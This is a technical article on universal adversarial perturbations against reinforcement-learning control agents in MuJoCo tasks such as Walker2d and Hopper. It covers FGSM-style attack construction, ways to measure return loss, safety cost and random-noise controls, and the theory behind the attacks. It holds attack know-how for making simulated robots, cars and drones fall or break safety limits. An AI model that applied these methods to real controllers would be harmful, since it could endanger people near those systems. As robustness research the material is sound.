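# Universal adversarial perturbations against continuous-control reinforcement learning agents in physics simulators

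## Simulated control tasks and perturbations of what the agent observes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The task is called continuous control when those actions are real numbers, such as the torques of a robot's motors. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a neural network. Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small, carefully chosen changes to the input that can change the output a great deal. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single vector that an attacker computes beforehand and adds to every input. For a simulated walking robot, it amounts to a constant error in the sensor readings, chosen to make the robot walk badly or fall.

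### The control loop in Walker2d

Walker2d is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. Six hinges connect its seven parts: a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, the reference documentation for the task, the policy receives 17 numbers at each time step. Eight are positions (the height of the torso, its tilt, and the angles of the six hinges) and nine are velocities (the forward and vertical speed of the torso, and the rates at which the torso and the hinges turn). The policy answers with six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. The simulator then advances the physics by 0.008 seconds and returns a new observation and a reward:

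r = 1 + (forward speed) − 0.001 · ‖a‖²

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright. The last term penalises effort, but running all six motors at full strength subtracts only 0.006. An episode ends early if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres, or if the torso tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). Otherwise it ends after 1000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time. Each episode starts from the same upright pose with a little random noise added.

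The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. A figure that stood still to the end would collect about 1000. One that walked at three metres per second would collect about 4000, but only about 1000 if it fell at step 250. A perturbation can therefore lower the return either by slowing the gait or by causing a single fall.

### MuJoCo, Gymnasium and the Control Suite

MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) simulates the physics. Google DeepMind's *Overview* describes it as a general-purpose engine for simulating jointed structures that touch their surroundings. Roboti first developed the engine. Google DeepMind acquired it and made it free to use in October 2021, then released the source code in May 2022. The engine is still in active development, and Google DeepMind's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 3.11.0 to 27 July 2026.

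MuJoCo computes motion, and a separate layer of software defines the observations, actions and rewards. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced the toolkit that made a set of MuJoCo robots into common test tasks, and *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the interface that the Farama Foundation now maintains. The tasks have changed between versions, so raw returns from older and newer papers may differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, and version 5 set both to 1.9. Version 5 also stopped giving the upright bonus to a robot that had already fallen.

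The DeepMind Control Suite also runs on MuJoCo but scores differently. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, designed nearly all its rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and fixed episodes at 1000 steps, so returns lie between 0 and 1000 on every benchmark task. Its walker also has six motors, but 24 observations. More important here, its tasks have no terminal states. A walker that falls loses reward while it is down but can earn reward again if the policy gets it back up. In Gymnasium, the same fall ends the episode. A perturbation that topples the body once could therefore look much more damaging in Gymnasium than in the Control Suite. The suite can also replace the joint readings with camera images, which changes the attacker's problem considerably.

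### Four ways to train the victim

The victim policy is the trained agent under attack, with its weights frozen. In MuJoCo studies it is usually trained with PPO, DDPG, TD3 or SAC. All four algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. The differences that matter here are whether the policy is random and what the critic takes as input. A critic of the form V(s) estimates how much reward will follow from state s, while one of the form Q(s, a) estimates how much will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with its policy.

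PPO, or proximal policy optimization, trains a stochastic policy, which outputs a probability distribution and draws the action from it. According to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, PPO's critic, V(s), takes only the observation as input. DDPG, or deep deterministic policy gradient, trains a policy that always gives the same action for the same observation, and its critic is Q(s, a). Training adjusts the policy's weights to increase Q(s, π(s)), where π(s) is the policy's action in s. DDPG adds noise to the actions during training for exploration, but according to OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, it adds none at test time.

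TD3 modifies DDPG by training two Q critics and using the lower of their estimates as the learning target, as *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) explains. It keeps DDPG's deterministic policy. SAC, or soft actor-critic, also has two Q critics, but its policy is stochastic and receives a bonus for randomness. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) contrasts this stochastic actor with DDPG's deterministic one. At test time, however, the implementation in OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic* drops the randomness and uses the mean action, so a SAC victim in an attack experiment may well be deterministic. It helps to check which mode the experimenters used.

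### Adding a vector to the observation

Without an attack, the action at time t is π(s_t). Under an additive observation perturbation it is

a_t = π(s_t + δ)

where δ is the attacker's vector. The true state stays as it was: the simulator goes on computing from s_t, and the reward still depends on what the body really does. Only the reading is false. (Theorists model this as a decision process with an adversary between the state and the agent.)

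The attacker works within a budget, ε. Usually, no coordinate of δ may exceed ε in absolute value, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The set of permitted vectors is called the ε-ball, though under this rule it is a box. With two coordinates, it is a square with sides of length 2ε.

A single perturbation budget for all coordinates makes little sense when they have different units. Walker2d mixes metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. A shift of 0.3 metres in the torso's height is a quarter of the range in which the figure counts as upright, while a shift of 0.3 radians per second in a swinging knee's speed may be negligible. The common remedy is to normalise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over many observations and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 metres for the height and 3 radians per second for the knee's speed (invented figures). A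 budget of 0.1 on the normalised observation then allows an error of one centimetre in the height and 0.3 radians per second in the knee's speed.

Perturbation budgets for images and joint readings are not directly comparable. Image studies usually rescale pixels to between 0 and 1 and justify a small ε by saying that a person could not see the change. This reasoning doesn't carry over to joint angles, which people don't view as they would an image. The budget there has to represent something else, such as a plausible sensor error or the size of change that would trigger a monitor's alarm, and papers do not always state which.

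### The fast gradient sign method

The quickest way to find a damaging vector inside the box is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. Take a loss L that is high when the network does badly. Compute its gradient with respect to the input, keep only the sign of each coordinate, and multiply by the budget:

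δ = ε · sign(∇L(s))

Suppose the loss is L = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and ε = 0.1. The gradient is (3, −2) and its signs are (+1, −1), so δ = (0.1, −0.1). This raises the loss by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the largest increase possible within the square. The other three corners change the loss by +0.1, −0.1 and −0.5. The average change over all four corners is zero, which is why random noise of the same size is a poor attack.

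The advantage of an adversarial perturbation over random noise grows with the number of coordinates. For a linear function with n weights of average size m, the FGSM vector shifts the output by εmn, as Goodfellow and colleagues note. If the weights are roughly equal in size, a perturbation with random signs typically shifts it by only about εm√n, which is smaller by a factor of √n. That factor is about 168 for an Atari agent that sees four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and about 4 for Walker2d, which has 17 observation values. Random noise should therefore be closer in strength to an attack on joint readings than to an attack on images. This is only a rough guess, because a policy network is not linear and its errors affect later states.

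FGSM is exact only for linear functions. In a real network the gradient changes within the box of allowed perturbations, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

An attacker targeting a walking robot wants to lower its return, but the return depends on up to a thousand steps of simulated physics and has no convenient gradient. The attacker therefore optimises a surrogate loss L, which can be built from a critic. With a V critic, the attacker can look for a δ that makes V(s + δ) low, which means a false reading that looks like a bad situation. With a Q critic, the attacker can make Q(s, π(s + δ)) low, which is the estimated value, in the true state, of the action that the misled policy takes.

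The second quantity is much more closely connected to behaviour. A policy may respond sensibly to a reading that the critic rates as bad, and Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, acknowledge this about their own V-based attacks. They also write that continuous-control agents have no Q for an attacker to exploit, which is true of the PPO agents they attacked but false of DDPG, TD3 and SAC.

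### One vector for every state

FGSM as just described gives a state-dependent perturbation: a new observation arrives, the attacker computes a new gradient, and δ changes. A universal perturbation stays the same at every step. The simplest way to get one is to collect k observations from the victim's normal behaviour and average the gradients before taking the sign:

δ = ε · sign( (1/k) Σ ∇L(s_i) )

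Tekgul and Marchal use this formula for one of their attacks. Averaging can weaken the attack in some states. Suppose the earlier example has a second state, where the gradient is (−1, −4). An attack on that state alone would choose (−0.1, −0.1) and raise the loss by 0.5. The average of the two gradients is (1, −3), so the universal vector is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the loss by 0.5 in the first state but only 0.3 in the second. If the two gradients had pointed in opposite directions, they would have cancelled, and no single vector would have raised the loss much in both states. So a universal perturbation can work only to the extent that the directions that raise the victim's loss are similar across states. It is not obvious that they would be similar in a walking gait, where the legs keep switching roles.

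In one intermediate scheme, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019) compute a perturbation from a few frames and apply it to later frames in the same episode (*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

Using a fixed vector restricts the attacker, but there are two good reasons to study such vectors in MuJoCo. The attacker needs no access to the network once the vector is ready, and a badly calibrated sensor can produce the same kind of constant offset without any attacker. These are better reasons than speed, which is the usual one. For a Walker2d agent, Tekgul and Marchal measured about nine seconds of computation in advance and then about 0.00003 seconds per step to add the vector, with about 0.008 seconds available. FGSM needed only about 0.0003 seconds per step, which also fits easily. They also object that FGSM must rewrite past observations in the agent's memory. This objection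 has force for Atari agents, which act on several stored frames, but little for Walker2d, where the policy acts on a single observation.

### Other points of attack, and what the attacker knows

Xiao and colleagues distinguish attacks that perturb the agent's observations, its actions and the environment's dynamics. An action perturbation changes the motor command after the policy has issued it, so the body executes π(s) + δ. A dynamics perturbation changes the body or the world, for instance the distribution of a robot's mass. In both cases the agent's observations are still correct. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add attacks on the reward and on the model itself, and find that most attacks still target the state and what the agent observes of it.

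Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. A white-box attacker has the victim's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may still be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. With such queries, the attacker can estimate a gradient by nudging each input coordinate up and down, which takes 34 queries for Walker2d and 56,448 for the four Atari frames, at two per coordinate. Withholding the weights therefore protects an agent that observes joint readings much less than one that observes images. Without queries, the attacker can train a substitute policy on the same task, compute the perturbation against it, and hope that the perturbation transfers to the victim.

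### From image classifiers to policies

Work on universal perturbations began with photographs, when Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small perturbation that would change the label a classifier gave to almost any photograph. Their algorithm goes through each image in a training set. If the current perturbation doesn't change the image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to the perturbation, and trims the result back to the size limit. With a limit of 10 per pixel value, in images whose largest values average around 250, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 78 to 94 per cent of unseen images across six networks. Shuffling the training images produced quite different perturbations for the same network.

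A few months later, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, made the first test-time attacks on trained policies. They computed a new FGSM perturbation for each input to agents playing four Atari games. Because each game has only a few possible actions, they could treat the policy as a classifier and push it away from its preferred action. In many cases, perturbations limited to 0.001 cut the score by half or more, even though changes that small would be lost in conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image. Attacks computed on substitute policies also worked, though less well. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) compared such attacks with random noise on Pong. Tekgul and Marchal later combined the two lines of work by applying universal perturbations to Atari agents and to PPO agents in two MuJoCo tasks.

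An attack on an image classifier can be scored one image at a time, because each label either changes or stays the same. In continuous control, a change in the observation nearly always changes the torques a little, and most of these changes are harmless. For example, a walking robot's foot may land a centimetre off, and the next step corrects it. The success of a perturbation therefore has to be measured by the return over the whole episode.

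## How the loss of performance is measured

To find out what a perturbation costs, an experimenter runs the victim policy for N episodes without the perturbation and N episodes with it, then compares the average returns. Write R_i(δ) for the return of episode i when the attacker adds δ to every observation. The mean return is

J(δ) = (1/N) Σ R_i(δ)

and J(0) is the natural return. The plain difference J(0) − J(δ) is hard to compare across tasks, because a good Hopper agent earns about 3000 and a good Reacher agent about −4. The usual remedy is the relative drop:

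D(δ) = (J(0) − J(δ)) / J(0)

The same formulas work for a state-dependent perturbation if δ stands for the attacker's rule instead of a single vector.

### Several attacks and several budgets

A test with a single attack measures the attack as much as the victim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, ran five attacks on each agent, one of them plain random noise, and scored the agent by its lowest mean return:

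J_low = min over k of J(δ_k)

One of their tasks was InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1000. Their DDPG agent scored 1000 without any perturbation and under four of the five attacks, but only 92 under the fifth. Tests with only the other four attacks would have shown no loss of performance. J_low is therefore only an upper limit on the worst-case return, and an untried attack may lower it.

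J_low can also be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates of mean return. Choosing the attack on one set of episodes and measuring its return on fresh ones removes this bias. The bias matters particularly for universal perturbations, because an attacker can easily generate hundreds of candidate vectors and keep the one that happened to do best.

Testing at a single perturbation budget ε can be as misleading as testing with a single attack, so some researchers plot the return as a curve, J(ε). Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) call these curves robustness profiles in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned HalfCheetah agents against perturbations of one fixed size and found that each agent performed well at that size but not at much smaller or larger ones. A test at one ε would have favoured the agent trained nearest to that value.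 *RoAd-RL* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, computes its robustness measures over several budgets and random seeds.

The curve of return against ε can also reveal a weak attack. A larger box contains every vector in a smaller one, so the return under the best possible attack can only fall or stay level as ε grows. If the measured return rises by more than the sampling error, the attack at the larger ε has missed more damaging vectors that were already in the smaller box.

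### Where the relative drop misleads

The table gives the results of Zhang, Chen and colleagues for DDPG agents trained without a defence. The relative drop is calculated from their figures.

| Task | Natural return | Lowest return over five attacks | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 92 | 90.8% |
| Ant | 1487 | 142 | 90.5% |
| Hopper | 3302 | 606 | 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 1870 | 790 | 57.8% |
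| Reacher | −4.37 | −27.87 | −538% |

For InvertedPendulum, the percentage means that the pole stayed up for 90.8 per cent less time. It has no such direct meaning for Reacher, a two-jointed arm that loses reward for effort and for the distance between its fingertip and a target. The best possible return for Reacher is therefore zero, and the formula gives −538 per cent, which would nominally be a gain.

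Dropping the minus sign doesn't help, because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. Adding a constant to the reward at every step would change the percentage drop without changing how the arm moves. Reacher episodes last 50 steps, so adding 1 per step would make the two returns 45.63 and 22.13, a drop of 51.5 per cent. Adding 10 per step would make the drop 4.7 per cent.

The same problem exists when returns are positive, though it is harder to see. If a Walker2d agent slows from three metres per second to a standstill but stays upright, its return drops from about 4000 to about 1000, a loss of 75 per cent. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, gets no bonus for staying upright, so an agent that stops there loses 100 per cent.

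One way round this is to measure the return against that of a policy that acts at random:

S(δ) = (J(δ) − J_rand) / (J(0) − J_rand)

A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the perturbed agent does no better than a random policy. In episodes of fixed length, adding a constant to every reward does not change the score. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) lists −43.21 as the return of a random policy on Reacher. With that value, the attacked agent in the table scores 0.39, so it has lost about 60 per cent of its advantage over a random policy.

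This measure depends heavily on J_rand, the score of a random policy. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) lists −4370.74 for a random policy on the next version of Reacher, and using that value reduces the loss to 0.5 per cent. The expert policy scored −231.18 in the 2019 paper and −4.09 in the 2016 one, so the two set-ups clearly differed. For HalfCheetah, the random policy's score also varies, from −282 in the 2016 paper to −1321 in the 2019 one and −272 in *imitation* (2022), which describes a library of imitation-learning code.

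The experimenter therefore has to measure J_rand with the same task version, reward and episode limit, rather than copy it from another paper. The experimenter also has to say what "random" means, since random torques and an untrained network can behave quite differently. The natural return must be well above J_rand, or dividing by the difference between them will magnify noise. The score can fall below zero, for example if a perturbed runner goes backwards, so it is better not to clip it at zero. For Hopper, where the 2016 paper gives a random return of 14.47, the correction only changes the loss from 81.6 to 82.0 per cent.

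### Early termination

Hopper is a one-legged robot with the same reward formula as Walker2d. According to Gymnasium's reference page, an episode ends after 1000 steps or as soon as the hopper is "unhealthy". *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper* sets a minimum torso height of 0.7 metres and a maximum tilt of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. HalfCheetah has no such limits, so its episodes always run to the last step.

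The return of an episode is the number of steps T times the average reward per step, r̄:

R = T · r̄

In HalfCheetah, T is always 1000, so a perturbation can lower the return only through r̄. In Hopper and Walker2d it can also lower T, which is often much easier. If a Hopper agent earns 3 per step, a perturbation that has no effect for 200 steps and then tips the robot over cuts the return from 3000 to 600, an 80 per cent drop. To cause the same drop in HalfCheetah, a perturbation has to hold the agent to a fifth of its speed for the whole episode, or flip it on its back early and keep it there. An 80 per cent drop is therefore weaker evidence of continuous disruption in Hopper than in HalfCheetah.

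The episode limit matters too. With a limit of 300 steps, the same fall at step 200 would have cost only 33 per cent.

In Hopper and Walker2d, an agent that stands still until the end of the episode earns a return of about 1000, so a return well below that nearly always means the agent fell early. In the table, every return under attack for these two tasks is below 1000.

The mean return can hide early termination. If half the episodes run to the end and earn 3000 while the other half end in a fall at 600, the mean is 1800, although no episode earned close to that. Episode lengths, or the share of episodes that end early, would reveal the split. An experimenter can also turn off early termination with Gymnasium's terminate_when_unhealthy option. But a victim trained with early termination has never practised getting up, so the test then includes states that are new to it.

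### Falls, speed and task success

Some studies measure movement directly. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested two simulated four-legged robots and gave three numbers for each attack: the average reward per step, the average forward speed, and the fall rate, which they define as

fall rate = number of falls / number of control steps

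They report losses of reward and speed as percentages of the unattacked value, but report the change in the fall rate per step as a difference between the two rates. This can make a large effect look small. On one robot, the strongest attack raised the fall rate from 0.025 to 0.746 per cent, a rise of 0.721 percentage points. If a fall were equally likely at every step, about 10 per cent of episodes allowed to run the full 400 steps, the maximum, would end in a fall without the attack, and about 95 per cent with it. The share of episodes that end in a fall is easier to interpret than a rate per step.

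Reward per step does not account for the episode length T, so a robot that runs well for one second and then falls can score as highly as one that runs well for four seconds.

For a task with a clear goal, the natural measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent achieves that goal. It has no arbitrary zero point and needs no normalisation. However, it is coarse, because an arm that reaches its target slowly and clumsily counts the same as one that goes straight there.

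### Safety cost

A perturbed agent can keep its return and still become dangerous. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked simulated cars and drones that had learned to respect limits on speed and position. At each step the simulator charges a cost c_t, which is 1 if the vehicle breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. The measure is the increase in the mean cost per episode:

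ΔJ_c = J_c(δ) − J_c(0), where J_c is the mean of Σ c_t

A ratio would be useless here because the cost without an attack is close to zero. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the largest perturbation budget lowered the return only from 256.5 to 246.7, but the average number of speeding steps per episode rose from 0.01 to 11.93. In a drone task, the return under attack rose with the budget, from 829 to 964, so larger perturbations would seem less harmful if only the return were measured. The cost, however, rose from about 9 to 256 in episodes of at most 300 steps.

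Early termination also distorts the cost, but in the opposite direction, because a drone that crashes at once has little time to break any limits. In another of the drone tasks, the cost per step rose from 0.092 at the smallest budget to 0.264 at the largest. Over the same range, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent, which reduced the total cost at the larger budgets. Fan and colleagues therefore also report the violation rate, Σ C_i / Σ T_i, where C_i is the cost of episode i and T_i is its length.

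Such measures are still uncommon. Wu and colleagues complain that researchers mainly evaluate performance and give too little attention to safety constraints and the amount of computation required. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 60 tasks, does include tasks with speed limits and penalties for falling.

### Changes in the action

All the measures so far require complete episodes. The change in the action needs only a state and a perturbation:

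d(s) = ‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖₂

For a stochastic policy, the experimenter compares two probability distributions instead of two actions. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. PPO usually draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a covariance Σ that is the same in every state. The formula that Zhang, Chen and colleagues give then reduces to

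D_KL = ½ (μ(s + δ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s + δ) − μ(s))

For a single motor, the KL divergence is the squared shift in the mean divided by 2σ². If a perturbation moves the mean torque from 0.2 to 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 when σ is 0.3 but 4.5 when σ is 0.1. KL divergences are therefore hard to compare between policies that differ in randomness. For a deterministic policy, such as DDPG's, the KL divergence is infinite whenever the action changes, so d(s) is the measure to use.

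Neither measure can replace the return. Against the DDPG Hopper agent, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran one attack that searches for the largest change in action at every step, and it lowered the return only from 3302 to 2745. An attack that searches for actions with a low estimated value lowered it to 606. They also calculated upper bounds on how far any permitted perturbation could move the action. In InvertedPendulum, the average bound was only slightly higher for the undefended agent (0.99) than for one with a defence (0.79), but the undefended agent's lowest return was 92 and the defended agent's was 1000. The actual changes in action may have been smaller than these bounds, but the direction and timing of a wrong action seem to matter more than its size. The change in action is useful for explaining a loss of return that has already been measured.

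### Raw and normalised budgets

A budget of 0.05 can mean two quite different things. If the attacker perturbs raw observations, every coordinate may change by 0.05 in its own unit. If the attacker perturbs normalised observations, coordinate i may change by

|δ_i| ≤ ε · σ_i

in raw units, where σ_i is the standard deviation of that coordinate. Take again the invented standard deviations of 0.1 metres for Walker2d's height and 3 radians per second for the speed of its knee. A raw budget of 0.05 allows an error of five centimetres in the height and 0.05 radians per second in the knee's speed. A normalised budget of 0.05 allows five millimetres and 0.15 radians per second. The raw budget is ten times as generous for the height and three times as strict for the knee, so no conversion factor can turn one into the other.

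Fan and colleagues do not normalise their perturbation budgets, which they note are specific to each environment. The budgets range from 0.003 in MetaDrive to 0.20 in some of the other tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues normalise theirs, but still used different values for each task, with 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper, 0.2 for Ant, 0.3 for InvertedPendulum and 1.5 for Reacher. The Reacher budget allows each reading to be wrong by one and a half times its normal spread. This is not a small perturbation, which is another reason not to compare the Reacher result with the others.

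The standard deviations depend on the data used to compute them. An agent that moves more vigorously has larger standard deviations, so the same ε allows larger physical errors. If they are calculated separately for each victim, two victims at the same ε face different attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoided this for their DDPG agents by using the standard deviations from the undefended baseline.

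The norm also determines how much an attacker can change each coordinate. In one experiment, Schott and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂, to at most 0.3. The attacker can then change all 17 of HalfCheetah's coordinates by about 0.07 each, or a single coordinate by the full 0.3.

A paper on universal perturbations can avoid these problems by printing the whole perturbation in metres and radians, which is simple because an attack on Walker2d consists of just 17 numbers.

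### Episodes and training runs

Published returns usually come with a "±", which can refer to the spread across episodes or across training runs. A single victim's return varies between episodes because its starting pose varies and, if its policy is stochastic, so do its actions. Training with the same algorithm but different random seeds produces different networks, and one may be much more fragile than another.

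If the returns from N episodes have a standard deviation s, the standard error of their mean is s/√N, and an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is the mean ± 1.96 · s/√N. As *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains, the standard deviation describes how much individual results vary, while the interval describes how well the experimenter knows the mean. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report means with standard deviations over 50 episodes. For the DDPG Walker2d agent, these are 1870 ± 1418 without an attack and 790 ± 985 with one. The standard errors are about 201 and 139, so the loss of 1080 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 600 to 1560. The agent certainly got worse, but giving the loss as 57.8 per cent implies far more precision than the data support.

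That interval concerns one trained network. A claim about DDPG in general needs several. With M trained victims and N episodes for each,

SE² = σ²_run / M + σ²_episode / (M · N)

If returns have a standard deviation of 1000 between training runs and 500 between episodes, testing 5 victims for 50 episodes each gives a mean return with a standard error of about 448. Increasing the episodes per victim from 50 to 1000 only lowers it to 447, so a substantial reduction requires training more victims. An experimenter who treats the 250 episodes as independent will calculate a standard error of about 71 and find nonexistent differences between algorithms.

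It is difficult to say how many runs are enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which several supposedly 95 per cent intervals, each computed from 10 runs, missed the mean of 250 runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found substantial uncertainty in median scores even with 50 runs, and recommends the interquartile mean, which was more stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes the interquartile mean as the mean of the middle half of the results.

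That is good advice for comparing how well algorithms learn, but risky for measuring robustness. If a perturbation makes a robot fall in a fifth of its episodes, the interquartile mean over episodes discards every fall and shows no loss. For safety-critical tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding a measure of the tail, the conditional value at risk:

CVaR_ρ(L) = E[ L | L ≥ q_ρ(L) ]

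The conditional value at risk is E[L | L ≥ q_ρ], where L is a loss, such as the safety cost, and q_ρ is the value that a fraction ρ of the episodes stay below. With ρ = 0.95, it is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of episodes. Estimating it takes many episodes, because the worst 5 per cent of 50 episodes is only two or three.

The number of episodes and runs varies widely between papers. Schott and colleagues use 20 episodes per checkpoint and three training seeds. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) averages over 1000 episodes in three independent experiments. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses 1000 episodes per attack, and estimates that testing eight training methods on one task took about 11,056 CPU-hours, mostly because the learned attackers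 must be trained separately for every victim. Testing a universal perturbation takes much less computation, so small samples are harder to justify for this kind of attack.

Researchers who train many victims often report results for only one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 11 DDPG agents for each method and reported the one with the median return under the strongest attack. *A Unified and Constrained View* reports the agent that did best under attack among those with good natural returns. If the attacked returns of a method's agents ranged evenly from 500 to 2300, the median agent would score 1400 and the best one 2300. The median better indicates what a new training run will produce. However, the agent with the median attacked return may have an atypical natural return, so its relative drop may also be atypical.

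### The random-noise control

Any disturbance of the sensors may cost some return, including one that nobody designed. The random-noise control separates the two effects by splitting the loss:

J(0) − J(δ) = [J(0) − J(noise)] + [J(noise) − J(δ)]

Only the second bracketed term is due to the choice of direction. For the Reacher agent, random noise lowered the return from −4.37 to −8.71, a drop of 4.34, or 18 per cent of the total loss.

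Comparison with random noise sometimes overturns an attack's apparent success. In one of Fan and colleagues' drone tasks, their attack raised the cost from 0 to 65.6 at a budget of 0.10, but random noise with the same budget raised it to 128.8.

Random noise used as a control has to match the attack in size and in how it changes over time. Noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of 0.58ε per coordinate, while an FGSM-type attack changes every coordinate by the full ε. Fan and colleagues therefore also test noise that sets each coordinate to −ε or +ε at random. Noise that changes at every step partly averages out as the body moves, but a constant error does not, so the right control for a universal perturbation is a random vector that stays the same for the whole episode. Some random vectors do more damage than others by chance, so the experimenter needs to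 test a few hundred to estimate what share of them do as much damage as the adversarial one.

### What a report of a drop must state

Gu and colleagues note that researchers often test robust policies in one-off environments, and there is still no common standard. Until there is one, a reader needs the following to interpret a drop in return:

- the task and its version, the episode limit, and whether a fall ends the episode
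- the natural return and the return under perturbation, as well as the percentage
- the norm and the budget, in raw or normalised units, with the standard deviations if normalised
- every attack or candidate vector tried, and whether the final test used fresh episodes
- the number of trained victims, the rule for choosing the one reported, the number of episodes, and the meaning of "±"
- the return under random noise of the same size, and whether that noise stayed fixed
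- the share of episodes that ended early, and the safety cost if the task has one

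## What theory says about a fixed perturbation

An attacker who must add the same vector at every step cannot react to what the robot is doing. A short argument shows that this restriction can never help the attacker. It is harder to determine how much the restriction weakens the attack, and in a toy control loop the effect ranges from none to large.

### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, whose attack results appear in the previous section. It extends the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards.

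The state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν and, for each state s, a set B(s) of false readings that the adversary may substitute for s. In the MuJoCo experiments, B(s) is the ε-ball around s. The agent acts on ν(s), while the world moves on from s:

a ~ π(· | ν(s)),  s′ ~ p(· | s, a)

When the victim's policy π and the perturbation ν are both fixed, together they form a single policy that acts in state s as π would in state ν(s). The perturbed victim is therefore a different policy in the unperturbed environment, so the ordinary theory of policies applies to it.

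Finding the strongest adversary against a frozen policy is itself a Markov decision process. The attacker's action is the false reading, and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The victim's value under the strongest attack satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ], with a ~ π(· | ŝ)

The strongest adversary therefore needs no randomness, and an attacker can look for it with an ordinary learning algorithm, as Sun and Zheng (2024) point out in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*.

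A universal perturbation is the special case ν(s) = s + δ, with the same δ in every state. The state-by-state minimum no longer works, because choosing δ for one state fixes it for all the others. The attacker has to find the δ that minimises the value of the whole policy π(s + δ). In Walker2d, δ has only 17 numbers, but a search is not guaranteed to find the best δ.

A fixed vector also destroys no information. According to *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024), an agent that faces a fixed perturbation rule has to solve a partially observable problem, in which the readings give only partial information about the true state. But an agent that knew a universal perturbation δ could subtract it, so the damage comes entirely from the frozen victim not knowing δ.

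### The best state-dependent attack is at least as strong

Every δ within the budget defines a permitted adversary, so the universal perturbations are a subset of the state-dependent ones. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. Therefore

lowest return, state-dependent ≤ lowest return, universal ≤ natural return

The second inequality holds because δ = 0 is within the budget. The argument does not depend on the robot, the network or the discount factor, so it also applies to the undiscounted return of a 1000-step episode.

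A fixed perturbation can do almost as much damage as an unrestricted attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe a toy world with three states and two actions, where the best policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. It earns 1 at every step, which at γ = 0.99 gives every state a value of 100. An adversary that can report any state as any other makes the agent choose wrongly everywhere and reduces all three values to 0. In a variant that is not in their paper, the adversary can only shift every reading down by one, with state 1 still read as state 1. The agent then gets stuck in state 2, and the values of the three states are 1, 0 and 1. An upward shift, however, leaves the values of states 2 and 3 at 100.

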